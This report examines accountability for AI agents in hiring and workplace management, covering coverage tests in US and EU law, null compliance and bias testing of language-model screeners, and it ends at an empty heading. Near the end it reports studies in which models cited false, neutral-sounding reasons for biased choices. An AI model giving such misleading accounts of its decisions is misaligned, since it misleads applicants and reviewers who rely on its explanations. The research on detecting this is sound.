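# Accountability when AI agents make or shape employment decisions

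## What AI agents do in hiring and management, and who is involved

Employers have sorted job applications with software for decades. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes how recruitment software moved from keyword search to models that learned from past applications to score how well a person fits a job, and then, from 2023, to large language models (AI models that read and write text). Some of the newest products are AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal, such as reading applications, interviewing and ranking, with little human input between steps. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) defines agentic AI similarly and adds that it can work with outside tools. Such agents now make or shape employment decisions, a term that covers hiring, promotion, pay, tasks, shifts,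 discipline and dismissal.

A hypothetical retailer receives 2,000 applications a year for jobs in its shops and buys an agent from a vendor to screen and interview applicants. The agent advances 400 of them to store managers, who choose whom to hire. The other 1,600 go no further. The same agent later rates the new employees' performance and proposes their shifts.

### The stages at which agents act

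The stages of recruitment are job design, sourcing (finding candidates), screening, interviewing and the offer. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters about these stages in late 2025 and found that they used generative AI from the start. Recruiters used it to draft job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and later to summarise the interviews. Most insisted that they alone made the decisions. Surati and her co-authors call the AI an "invisible architect" because the recruiter's final choice rests on criteria and summaries it has already produced. The study shows how this influence works, but it can't show how common it is, because the sample is small and everyone in it had used generative AI in hiring.

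LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is an agent that finds and screens candidates. HR Dive reported that it asks the recruiter clarifying questions about the role, evaluates profiles, résumés and answers to screening questions, and can prescreen people through LinkedIn's messaging service. ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* describes separate sub-agents for intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach, screening and learning from the recruiter's behaviour. ZenML (2026) also describes a LinkedIn agent for small businesses that handles hiring from writing the job description to conducting a screening interview. Because these accounts rest on LinkedIn's own description of its products, they are weak evidence that the agents pick the right people, though good evidence of how the agents are designed.

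The evidence on interviewing is better. Zhao and Wei summarise a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) at a firm that received 70,884 applications. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Among the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or AI interviewer, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and made every hiring decision. Most of the jobs were entry-level service roles, which is close to the retailer's case, but the retailer has handed over the choice of who goes forward, which the firm in the experiment left to its recruiters.

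Workday's applicant-screening platform is the obvious example of ranking and filtering. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, reports that Workday disclosed about 1.1 billion processed applications in the discrimination suit Mobley v. Workday. At an early stage of that case the judge read the software as "recommending some candidates to move forward and rejecting others". (Chang's title uses "agent" in the legal sense, a person or company that acts on another's behalf. Software engineers mean something else by the word.)

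After hiring, the same kind of software can draft performance reviews from sales and attendance records, propose a rota, flag repeated lateness and recommend a warning or dismissal. Algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor, rate or discipline workers, is older than AI agents. There is much less evidence on agents in management than in hiring, and Zhao and Wei's review does not cover what happens after a person starts the job. The retailer's use of one agent for both hiring and management is therefore more a plausible extension of current products than an example of common practice.

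### How many employers use AI

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, a response rate of roughly 10%. Bonney and colleagues place retail among the lagging sectors. In the EU, 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu.

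Survey estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% from a different business survey. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in who responded and what they were asked.

None of these numbers is about hiring. The closest figures come from a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the US professional body for human resources (HR) staff, of its research panel. *The State of AI in HR 2026* found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. SHRM reported separately that the most common recruiting uses were writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews. SHRM did not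 weight the answers and gives the sample size as both 1,908 and 1,722 people, so the percentages are best treated as rough. They also cover all kinds of AI, from tools that edit job adverts to agents that reject applicants.

The most important figure for accountability is how often software rejects applicants with no human involved, and the available numbers are close to useless. In one vendor's survey, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them (WICPA, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds*, 2026). In a rival vendor's survey, 6% said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review (CPA Practice Advisor, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). The surveys asked different questions, but the questions were too similar for both figures to be reliable.

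### What changes when a scoring tool becomes an agent

A scoring tool takes in an application and returns a number, which a person then decides how to use. Zhao and Wei reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, gathers information with tools and chooses its next step based on what it finds. Their scale of automation has five levels: rewriting or extracting text, recommending from a fixed pool, supporting a decision over several stages, searching and asking questions adaptively, and acting on the outside world, such as by contacting a candidate. They record separately what an employer permits the software to do, because a system that can do more may be permitted only to recommend.

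Six of the 40 coded works reached the top two levels. None established that software can safely make the final employment decision alone. The retailer would say that its agent doesn't make final decisions, since store managers do the hiring. Managers did make the final decision for the 400, but the agent made it for the 1,600.

Longer chains of steps give errors more room to build up. Suppose 300 of the retailer's applicants would do the job well, and the agent works in four steps: reading the application, checking it against the requirements, interviewing and scoring. Suppose also that each step keeps 95% of the good applicants who reach it, and that the errors are independent. Then the share who get through is

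0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or about 244 people. Each step looks accurate on its own, yet 56 good applicants have gone before a store manager sees a name. Later steps can't bring them back: as Zhao and Wei point out, even a perfect ranking can't rescue a candidate who never entered the pool. Agents also fail in ways a scoring tool cannot, such as merging the records of two people or relying on a web page that has gone out of date.

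People would catch some of this if they checked the work between steps. But one recruiter told Surati and her co-authors that she could take the 15% of applicants an agent had approved and move them to interview "almost blindly".

Agents also give reasons in ordinary prose. A store manager can learn very little from a score of 62, but anyone can check a claim such as "no evidence of weekend availability" against the application. Because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has no basis in the evidence, Zhao and Wei want explanations tested against the source documents rather than for plausibility, with each criterion marked as supported, contradicted or unknown. The "unknown" label matters because an applicant who didn't mention weekends may still be willing to work them. However, a recruiter who passed AI interview summaries to hiring managers told Surati et al. that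 colleagues very rarely reviewed the transcripts.

An agent can change after the employer has bought it. Most agents run on a large language model, and when the vendor replaces or updates that model, the same job application may get a different result. The retailer could test its agent in January and be running a materially different one in June without changing any settings. An agent that learns from recruiters' behaviour can change even without an update. Zhao and Wei therefore treat any test result as an observation of the agent on one date. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the lawyers Jennie Cunningham and Amanda Witt advise employers to require the vendor, by contract, to notify them of changes.

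### The parties

| Party | Role | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor ("provider" in EU law, "developer" in Colorado's) | Builds or sells the agent | The company that supplies and updates it |
| Employer (the "deployer") | Uses the agent and makes employment decisions with it | The retailer, including its store managers |
| Auditor | Measures how outcomes differ between groups | An outside firm with no stake in the result |
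| Regulator | Enforces the rules | In New York City, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Applicant or worker | Lives with the decision | 2,000 applicants a year, and the staff |

The parties involved differ in what they know and what they can control. The vendor knows how the agent works but may never learn how the people it recommended turned out. The employer knows how they turned out but usually cannot inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules. Chang argues that employers still have real control because they can override individual results, audit the outputs, switch features off or end the contract. An auditor depends on data from the vendor and the employer. The applicant generally sees only a rejection; Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, says his often arrived within minutes.

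The table leaves out the developer of the underlying language model, which may not know that anyone is using its model to hire shop staff. Sometimes there is no specialist vendor, and recruiters use a general-purpose chatbot directly. Most of the recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study listed ChatGPT among their tools, and one asked it for a percentage match between a résumé and a job description.

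### What accountability can mean

People who call for accountability may be asking for reasons, correction of errors, or compensation for harm. Suppose the retailer's agent mishears an applicant's answer about weekend work and rejects her. Giving reasons means telling her that the agent marked her as unavailable at weekends. Correcting the error means that someone with authority to change the result listens to the recording and reinstates her application. If the shop has already filled the job, the remaining remedy is compensation for lost wages, with a dispute over whether the retailer or the vendor owes it.

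An employer can deliver one of these without the others. The retailer might explain the rejection accurately and refuse to reopen it, or settle a claim without ever finding out what went wrong. In practice, reasons tend to come first, since an applicant who doesn't know why the agent rejected her has little to contest. Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee any of the three. Zhao and Wei cite two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which applicants thought better of the organisation when a manager reviewed an AI rejection, but the studies did not establish that the reviewed decisions were fairer or more accurate. The recruiter who advanced people almost blindly said she still felt in control because she was "the responsible one". She may well have been responsible, but she was poorly placed to explain a decision or notice a wrong one.

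### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A bad employment decision is not always discriminatory. US law recognises two main forms of discrimination, and the distinction between them matters in most of the rules and court cases on hiring software.

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. If the retailer instructed its agent to rank applicants over 50 last, that would be disparate treatment, and the instruction would be evidence of intent.

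Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. Suppose the agent favours applicants who live near the shop, on the theory that they will arrive on time, and the neighbourhood is mostly white. It advances 280 of 1,200 white applicants (23%) and 120 of 800 Black applicants (15%). The home address has acted as a proxy for race, even though nobody mentioned race. The Washington Legal Foundation paper describes an Illinois rule, in force since January 2026, that bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups in AI-assisted decisions. Such a gap does not settle a case, because a US employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business.

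Disparate-impact claims fit cases about software better than intentional-discrimination claims do, because the applicant does not have to prove intent. In Mobley v. Workday, the court dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims at an early stage but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Federal agencies have stepped back from disparate-impact enforcement since an April 2025 executive order made it a low priority. As Chang notes, the order did not change the text of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

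## Working out which tools and decisions the rules cover

An employer needs to know what software its staff use before it can tell which rules apply. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023), advised employers to ask HR and recruitment teams which AI tools they were using or considering, and then to check whether each tool met the legal definition. Purchase records alone will miss some tools, because staff can use a chatbot such as ChatGPT without telling the purchasing department.

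The inventory should list uses rather than products, because one product can do several jobs and the law may treat each differently. The retailer bought a single agent, but its inventory has seven lines:

| Use | What the agent produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job adverts | Text, including a list of requirements | A recruiter edits and posts it |
| Reading applications | A structured record of each applicant | The agent uses it for scoring |
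| Interviewing | A transcript and summary | The agent uses them for scoring |
| Scoring and ranking | A score out of 100 and a rank | A recruiter sends 400 people to store managers |
| Booking second interviews | A calendar slot | The applicant turns up |
| Rating staff | A monthly performance rating | A manager reads it before pay reviews |
| Proposing shifts | A draft rota | A manager approves it |

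For each line, the retailer also needs to note where the job is and where the applicant lives. Connecticut's law covers decisions about Connecticut residents. Colorado's also protects people who live elsewhere, if a company doing business in Colorado is assessing them for an opportunity there. The most useful entry is whether anyone opens the file of a person the agent ranks low, because several of the tests below depend on this.

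### New York City: how much weight the output carries

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit and notices for any automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The statute, which Inside Privacy quotes in *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". "Substantially assist" could mean almost anything. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to three situations:

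- the employer relies "solely" on the output, "with no other factors considered";
- the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and weights it "more than any other criterion in the set";
- the employer uses the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

Suppose the retailer's recruiter gives the agent's score 30% of the weight, work experience 40% and availability 30%. The agent is not an AEDT, because its score is not the most heavily weighted criterion. If the recruiter swaps the weights of score and experience, the agent becomes one. If the recruiter instead uses four criteria weighted at 25% each, the agent is not an AEDT, because its score weighs no more than the other criteria.

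The rule is stricter about the stage at which a tool is used. An employer that uses a tool only for early résumé screening still needs an audit, even though people make the final hiring decision. But an agent that only searches for people to approach is not screening candidates, because a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific position. The rule also excludes software that only transcribes interviews or converts résumés between formats. Decisions about shifts, discipline and dismissal are not covered either, since the law deals with hiring and promotion.

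The department narrowed the definition of an AEDT after the first round of public comments, to give it "greater focus". After the second round, it widened the list of technologies that count. As a result, the definition covers many kinds of software but few ways of using them.

### Colorado and Connecticut: whether the output changes the outcome

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which includes selecting someone for a job and setting their pay. To meet this definition, the output must both be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count.

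A score that carries 20% of the weight can still push an applicant below the cutoff. That is enough for Colorado's rules to cover it, even if another criterion counts for more. New York's rules would not cover it in that case.

Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, even though Surati and colleagues described the influence of AI summaries. A plain summary of an interview is probably outside the law, but one that ends "strong fit for weekend shifts" looks more like a recommendation. The statute also excludes "routine scheduling", but only if it does not materially influence things such as pay or selection. The attorney general may write rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and examples, which employers will need for borderline cases like these.

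Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026). The law requires notices about "automated employment-related decision technology". LexBlog shortens this to AEDT, which is also the abbreviation for New York's term, so the two laws are easy to confuse. In Connecticut the output must be a "substantial factor" in the decision, meaning one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" and is "not a de minimis factor". This test is much closer to Colorado's than to New York's, despite the word "substantial". Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* gives examples that include candidate-fit scores, ranked lists, filters that exclude people and labels such as "high potential".

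Connecticut's law also covers a long list of decisions, including recruitment, promotion, discipline, discharge, selection for training and the terms of employment, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. The retailer's staff ratings could therefore bring it under that law even if it had never used the agent for hiring. In New York City, the same ratings would be covered only if the retailer used them for promotions.

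### The EU AI Act: what the provider built the system for

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 4 covers employment. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those intended to place targeted job adverts, "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Point 4(b) covers systems intended to make decisions on the terms of work, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers.

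A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so it is settled before any employer switches the system on. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". In one example, which closely resembles the retailer's agent, a tool scores and ranks applicants, and recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission still treats the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

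Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that is on the list but does limited work. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepare for an assessment without making one.

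The retailer's interview-booking function would qualify for the exemption on its own. So would a tool that checks a professional licence against an official register, or one that polishes the wording of a manager's finished promotion report. A system that drafts job adverts is exempt if a recruiter supplies the required skills and the system only writes them up, but the Commission considers it high-risk if it decides which skills the job requires.

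A provider can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Scoring job applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. A vendor also can't qualify for the exemption by splitting its agent into small components and claiming that each one is procedural. If linked components together influence a decision, the European Commission would assess them as one system, and it mentions agentic systems specifically.

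Under point 4(b), a small difference in how a shift scheduler assigns shifts can decide whether it is high-risk. A scheduler that fills slots according to the availability workers have entered is not covered. The Commission's example of a high-risk scheduler, from retail and logistics, ranks workers on punctuality, declined shifts and customer ratings, and gives the best shifts to those at the top. The retailer would have to find out how its agent assigns shifts.

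The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't avoid the high-risk category just by forbidding employment uses in its terms of service while its examples or marketing promote them. An employer may take on the provider's legal obligations if it sets up a chatbot to rank applicants when the provider did not intend it for recruitment. Employers are unlikely to expect this when a recruiter starts pasting résumés into a chat window.

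The guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines could still change before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems take effect, which the European Commission says will now happen on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the amendments delaying the rules got final approval in June 2026.

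### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling: when a score is the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. On a literal reading, an employer could avoid the article by having a person click "reject".

The Court of Justice closed off much of that route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a credit score for a person known as OQ, and the bank refused OQ a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decided whether to lend. Otherwise, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22" (quoted in Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*), because neither company would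 have made an automated decision in the legal sense.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". An employer can therefore apply the test partly by counting how often recruiters depart from the score. If the agent ranks 1,600 applicants below the cutoff, a recruiter who advances 200 of them anyway is exercising judgment, but one who advances only three is drawing strongly on the score, whatever company policy calls her role. The Court set no percentage, so a wide range of cases between these two remains uncertain.

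*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by Bristows, explains that the ruling also extended Article 22 to companies that generate scores for others. It describes the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. It is less certain how far this applies to hiring. SCHUFA was an independent agency, whereas a recruitment vendor often scores applicants on the employer's instructions. The employer may then be responsible for both the score and the rejection, in which case the gap the Court closed, where responsibility was split between two companies, would not arise. The reasoning about a person who merely passes on the software's answer would still be relevant.

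### The retailer's agent under each test

Suppose the retailer has shops in New York City, Colorado, Connecticut and the EU, and the agent scores and ranks all 2,000 applicants. In one version, a recruiter reads every file with the agent's score beside it and chooses 400 to pass on to the store managers. In the other, she opens only the top 400 files, and nobody looks at the remaining 1,600.

| Law | Key words | Recruiter reads all 2,000 files | Recruiter opens only the top 400 |
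|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "solely"; "more than any other criterion"; "overrule" | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules her view | Yes: rank alone eliminates 1,600 people |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Probably, if the score affects whom she picks | Yes |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | "substantial factor" | Probably, if the score meaningfully alters whom she picks | Yes |
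| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 4 | "evaluate candidates" | Yes: high-risk | Yes: high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely"; "draws strongly" | No, unless she nearly always follows the score | Probably, for the 1,600 |

Because the software is identical in both versions, the EU AI Act treats them the same way, and the vendor can tell the retailer before it buys whether the Act covers the software. The vendor can't do this for New York City's rules, because their coverage depends on how one recruiter spends her week.

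It also depends on whether the recruiter reads the files. At three minutes each, 2,000 files take 100 hours and 400 take 20. If the system's logs show that she finished all 2,000 in 15 hours, an average of 27 seconds each, the retailer would have trouble persuading anyone that the score was a minor criterion. New York's rule gives no method for establishing the weight of a criterion that a recruiter applies without recording it.

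In a third version, the recruiter could read all 2,000 files and make her choices before she sees any scores, and the retailer could keep the scores only for later research. The retailer would then fall outside the New York, Colorado and Connecticut tests, and probably outside Article 22, but it would also lose most of its reason for buying the agent.

### Null compliance

New York City employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and an employer that concludes they don't has nothing to publish. So when a company's website shows no bias audit, an outsider can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, uses one in a way it considers outside the law, or is breaking the law.

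Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Null Compliance*, after trying to measure compliance from the outside. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job seeker would, for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and transparency notices from 13, under 5% in each case. The researchers did not conclude that more than 95% of the employers were ignoring the law, because some unknown share of the 373 without a published audit may have had no duty to publish one. The counts therefore can't show how many employers broke the law, though they are good evidence that few applicants will ever see an audit.

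Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below that level is a sign of disparate impact. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues note that employer discretion could also explain the results. An employer that privately gets a bad result has a strong reason to reconsider whether its tool is an AEDT.

The same gap weakens complaints. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites the public to report employers that used an AEDT without the required audit. To report one, an applicant would need to know that the employer used the software and how heavily the recruiter weighted its score. The notice that might have told her about the software is also missing.

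Under the EU AI Act, a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, which the European Commission encourages employers to check before they buy. Authorities can then find the providers that claimed the exemption and ask for their reasons. Registration does not catch providers that say Annex III never covered their product, because they have no exemption to register.

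### How wide the definition should be

The main arguments for a narrow definition are cost and certainty. Audits, notices and records cost money, and a small employer may drop a harmless tool if it can't tell whether the rules apply. ArentFox Schiff, in *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*, considered Connecticut's wording broad enough to cover many kinds of common HR software. If every applicant tracking system triggers a notice, applicants will soon ignore the notices, including the few that matter.

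Colorado's experience is the usual evidence for this view. Businesses criticized the broad risk-management and impact-assessment duties in the state's 2024 AI law, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the law as "excessive State regulation", and Holland & Knight (2026) report that an AI developer sued in April 2026 with the Justice Department's support. The legislature replaced the law the following month. But the complaints Lathrop GPM describes were more about what covered companies had to do than about which companies the law covered. The replacement cut the duties and still applies to any score that makes a real difference to the outcome. Other legislatures worried about cost can also cut duties without exempting most tools.

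The better argument for New York's approach is certainty, which would be persuasive if employers assigned weights to their criteria. Some do, but many recruiters form an impression from a file, and a language model's recommendation written as a paragraph of prose has no stated weights either. For employers who rely on such impressions or recommendations, "more than any other criterion" is about as hard to apply as "materially influence", even though it sounds more precise.

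The main argument against narrow definitions is that they are easy to avoid. The retailer could leave its New York process unchanged and add a sentence to its hiring policy saying that recruiters give the agent's score less weight than experience. This would cost nothing, and no outsider could check whether the sentence was true, though the retailer might believe it. The broader tests are harder to avoid this way because they depend on whether the score changed who got through, which an employer's own records can show.

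Broad tests leave doubtful cases, such as an interview summary that reads like a recommendation, and it may take years of rules and rulings to resolve them. That seems a smaller problem than a law that employers can avoid by writing a policy document. New York could fix part of its problem without changing the definition by requiring employers that use scoring software but consider it out of scope to publish a short explanation of why. Others could then check the reason for a missing audit.

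## Testing an agent for bias and accuracy before use

An employer or vendor can run four main tests on a hiring agent before using it on real applicants:

- a validity test, which checks whether the agent's scores predict who will do the job well;
- a correspondence test, which compares matched applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership;
- a counterfactual test, which makes a small change to one application and checks whether the result flips;
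- a repeat-run test, which submits the same application several times.

Validity comes first because an agent that picked people at random would treat every group alike and still be useless.

### Validity: does the score predict job performance?

The most direct validity test compares the agent's scores with how people later did in the job. The retailer could run the agent on the old applications of its current shop staff and see whether those with high scores sold more, turned up more reliably or stayed longer. But the retailer doesn't know how the people it turned away would have done, so this test can't show whether the agent is right to give low scores to a kind of applicant the retailer has never hired. The retailer would learn more if its store managers also interviewed 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 1,600 with the lowest scores, without seeing those scores, and hired the ones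 they liked. That takes up managers' time, and the retailer may have to wait a year before it has any performance to compare.

Outside researchers rarely have performance records, so they test whether a model can pick the candidate who is better qualified on paper. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job adverts and used language models to write résumés that exactly met the requirements. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications, so every pair had a known right answer. Then they asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of correct picks for four of the models. The ranges come from two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

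| Model | Candidates one qualification apart | Candidates three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Many applicants for the same shop job will differ only slightly, so the middle column matters more to the retailer. For most models, around nine in ten errors were refusals to choose. A recruiter could resolve those, but an agent that has to rank everyone can't refuse. When Castleman and colleagues switched to real anonymised résumés from Reddit, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. Newer and larger models generally did better, so a current one may well beat these figures.

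Even a perfect result would show only that the agent can match a résumé to an advert. If the retailer's advert requires two years of shop experience, and experience makes no difference to performance, an agent that applies the advert correctly will reject people who would do the job well.

Whether an agent gives a score or a yes-or-no answer also affects validity. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, with 20 runs per résumé. Scores out of 100 generally reflected missing qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. For a software engineering job, one model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time they asked for a yes or no.

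Roy and colleagues also found that the cutoff best matching each model's own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73. If the retailer keeps its cutoff at 60 when the vendor switches models, it may change its hiring standard without meaning to.

### Correspondence: do matched applications get the same result?

Economists developed this test to study human employers, sending out fictitious applications under different names and counting the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early versions for AI that found disparities. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three embedding models, which match texts by similarity, favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found moderate race and gender gaps in how models assessed applicants for teaching jobs.

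Newer models often tilt the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and built 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name. Each model answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men's and women's names. Here are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points:

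| Model | White callback rate minus Black | Male callback rate minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male names. The 13 later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they first tried to train out bias, and that newer models have moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general, and the evidence for a return to neutral comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

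The racial gap comes entirely from pairs in which the two versions got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of these. Only the white-named version got a yes in 953 of them, and only the Black-named version in the other 443, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

A small test would probably have missed this difference. With 200 pairs, the same model would produce about 12 split decisions, perhaps 8 against 4, which could easily happen by chance. With 2,000 pairs, the split would be about 79 to 37, which would almost never happen by chance. A vendor's finding of "no significant difference" from a few hundred pairs is therefore weak evidence that its agent is unbiased.

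The average can also hide how often the answers within a pair differ. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.01 points.

Castleman and colleagues found a similar bias when they had models choose between equally qualified candidates. The models generally picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction a failure of equal treatment, since the rejected candidate is no less qualified.

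An agent can pass a correspondence test and still have a disparate impact. In the earlier example, the retailer's agent disadvantaged Black applicants by favouring people who lived near the shop. A test that changes only the applicant's name wouldn't detect this, because both versions have the same address and get the same score.

### Counterfactual: does a small change flip the outcome?

A counterfactual test can catch the address problem, because it starts from a real application and changes whatever the tester suspects. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces the details that signal a protected group with those of the favoured group, scores the application again and calculates

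shift = original score − score after the change.

Suppose the retailer's cutoff is 60, and an applicant from a mostly Black neighbourhood scores 57. With an address near the shop, she would score 63. The shift is −6, and she loses the interview because of her address. Another applicant whose score would rise from 30 to 36 with the same change of address has the same shift, but the agent would reject him either way.

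This makes the test useful for deciding which rejections a person should review first. On US census data, Barach found that reviewing 5% of decisions would identify 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if reviewers selected cases by group membership. These figures deserve somewhat less weight because "harmed" means that the result flips under Barach's own test, and the data concerned people's incomes rather than job applications. The method also finds only the proxies that someone thought to list.

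Changes unrelated to a protected group can also reverse results. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes tests that changed how a résumé presented a candidate's skills without changing the skills themselves. Models that were better at identifying the stronger candidate were not necessarily more consistent when the presentation changed.

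The order of the résumés also matters. All four models Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. If the retailer's agent compares applicants in pairs, the order in which they applied could determine who gets an interview. The vendor can check for this by running every comparison in both orders.

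Roy and colleagues also swapped surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes for other surnames. They found no overall effect, but some individual gaps were large. On one weakened IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" a score of 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, though both had scored 85 on the full version. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the differences ran in both directions. The cases are therefore weak evidence of caste bias, but better evidence that a model can be fair on average and still be unfair to individual applicants.

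Reading an agent's explanations is no substitute for testing it with changed inputs. Castleman and colleagues found that models justified choosing between equal candidates by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found neutral-sounding justifications throughout the step-by-step reasoning that models wrote before biased decisions.

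### Repeat runs: does the agent agree with itself?

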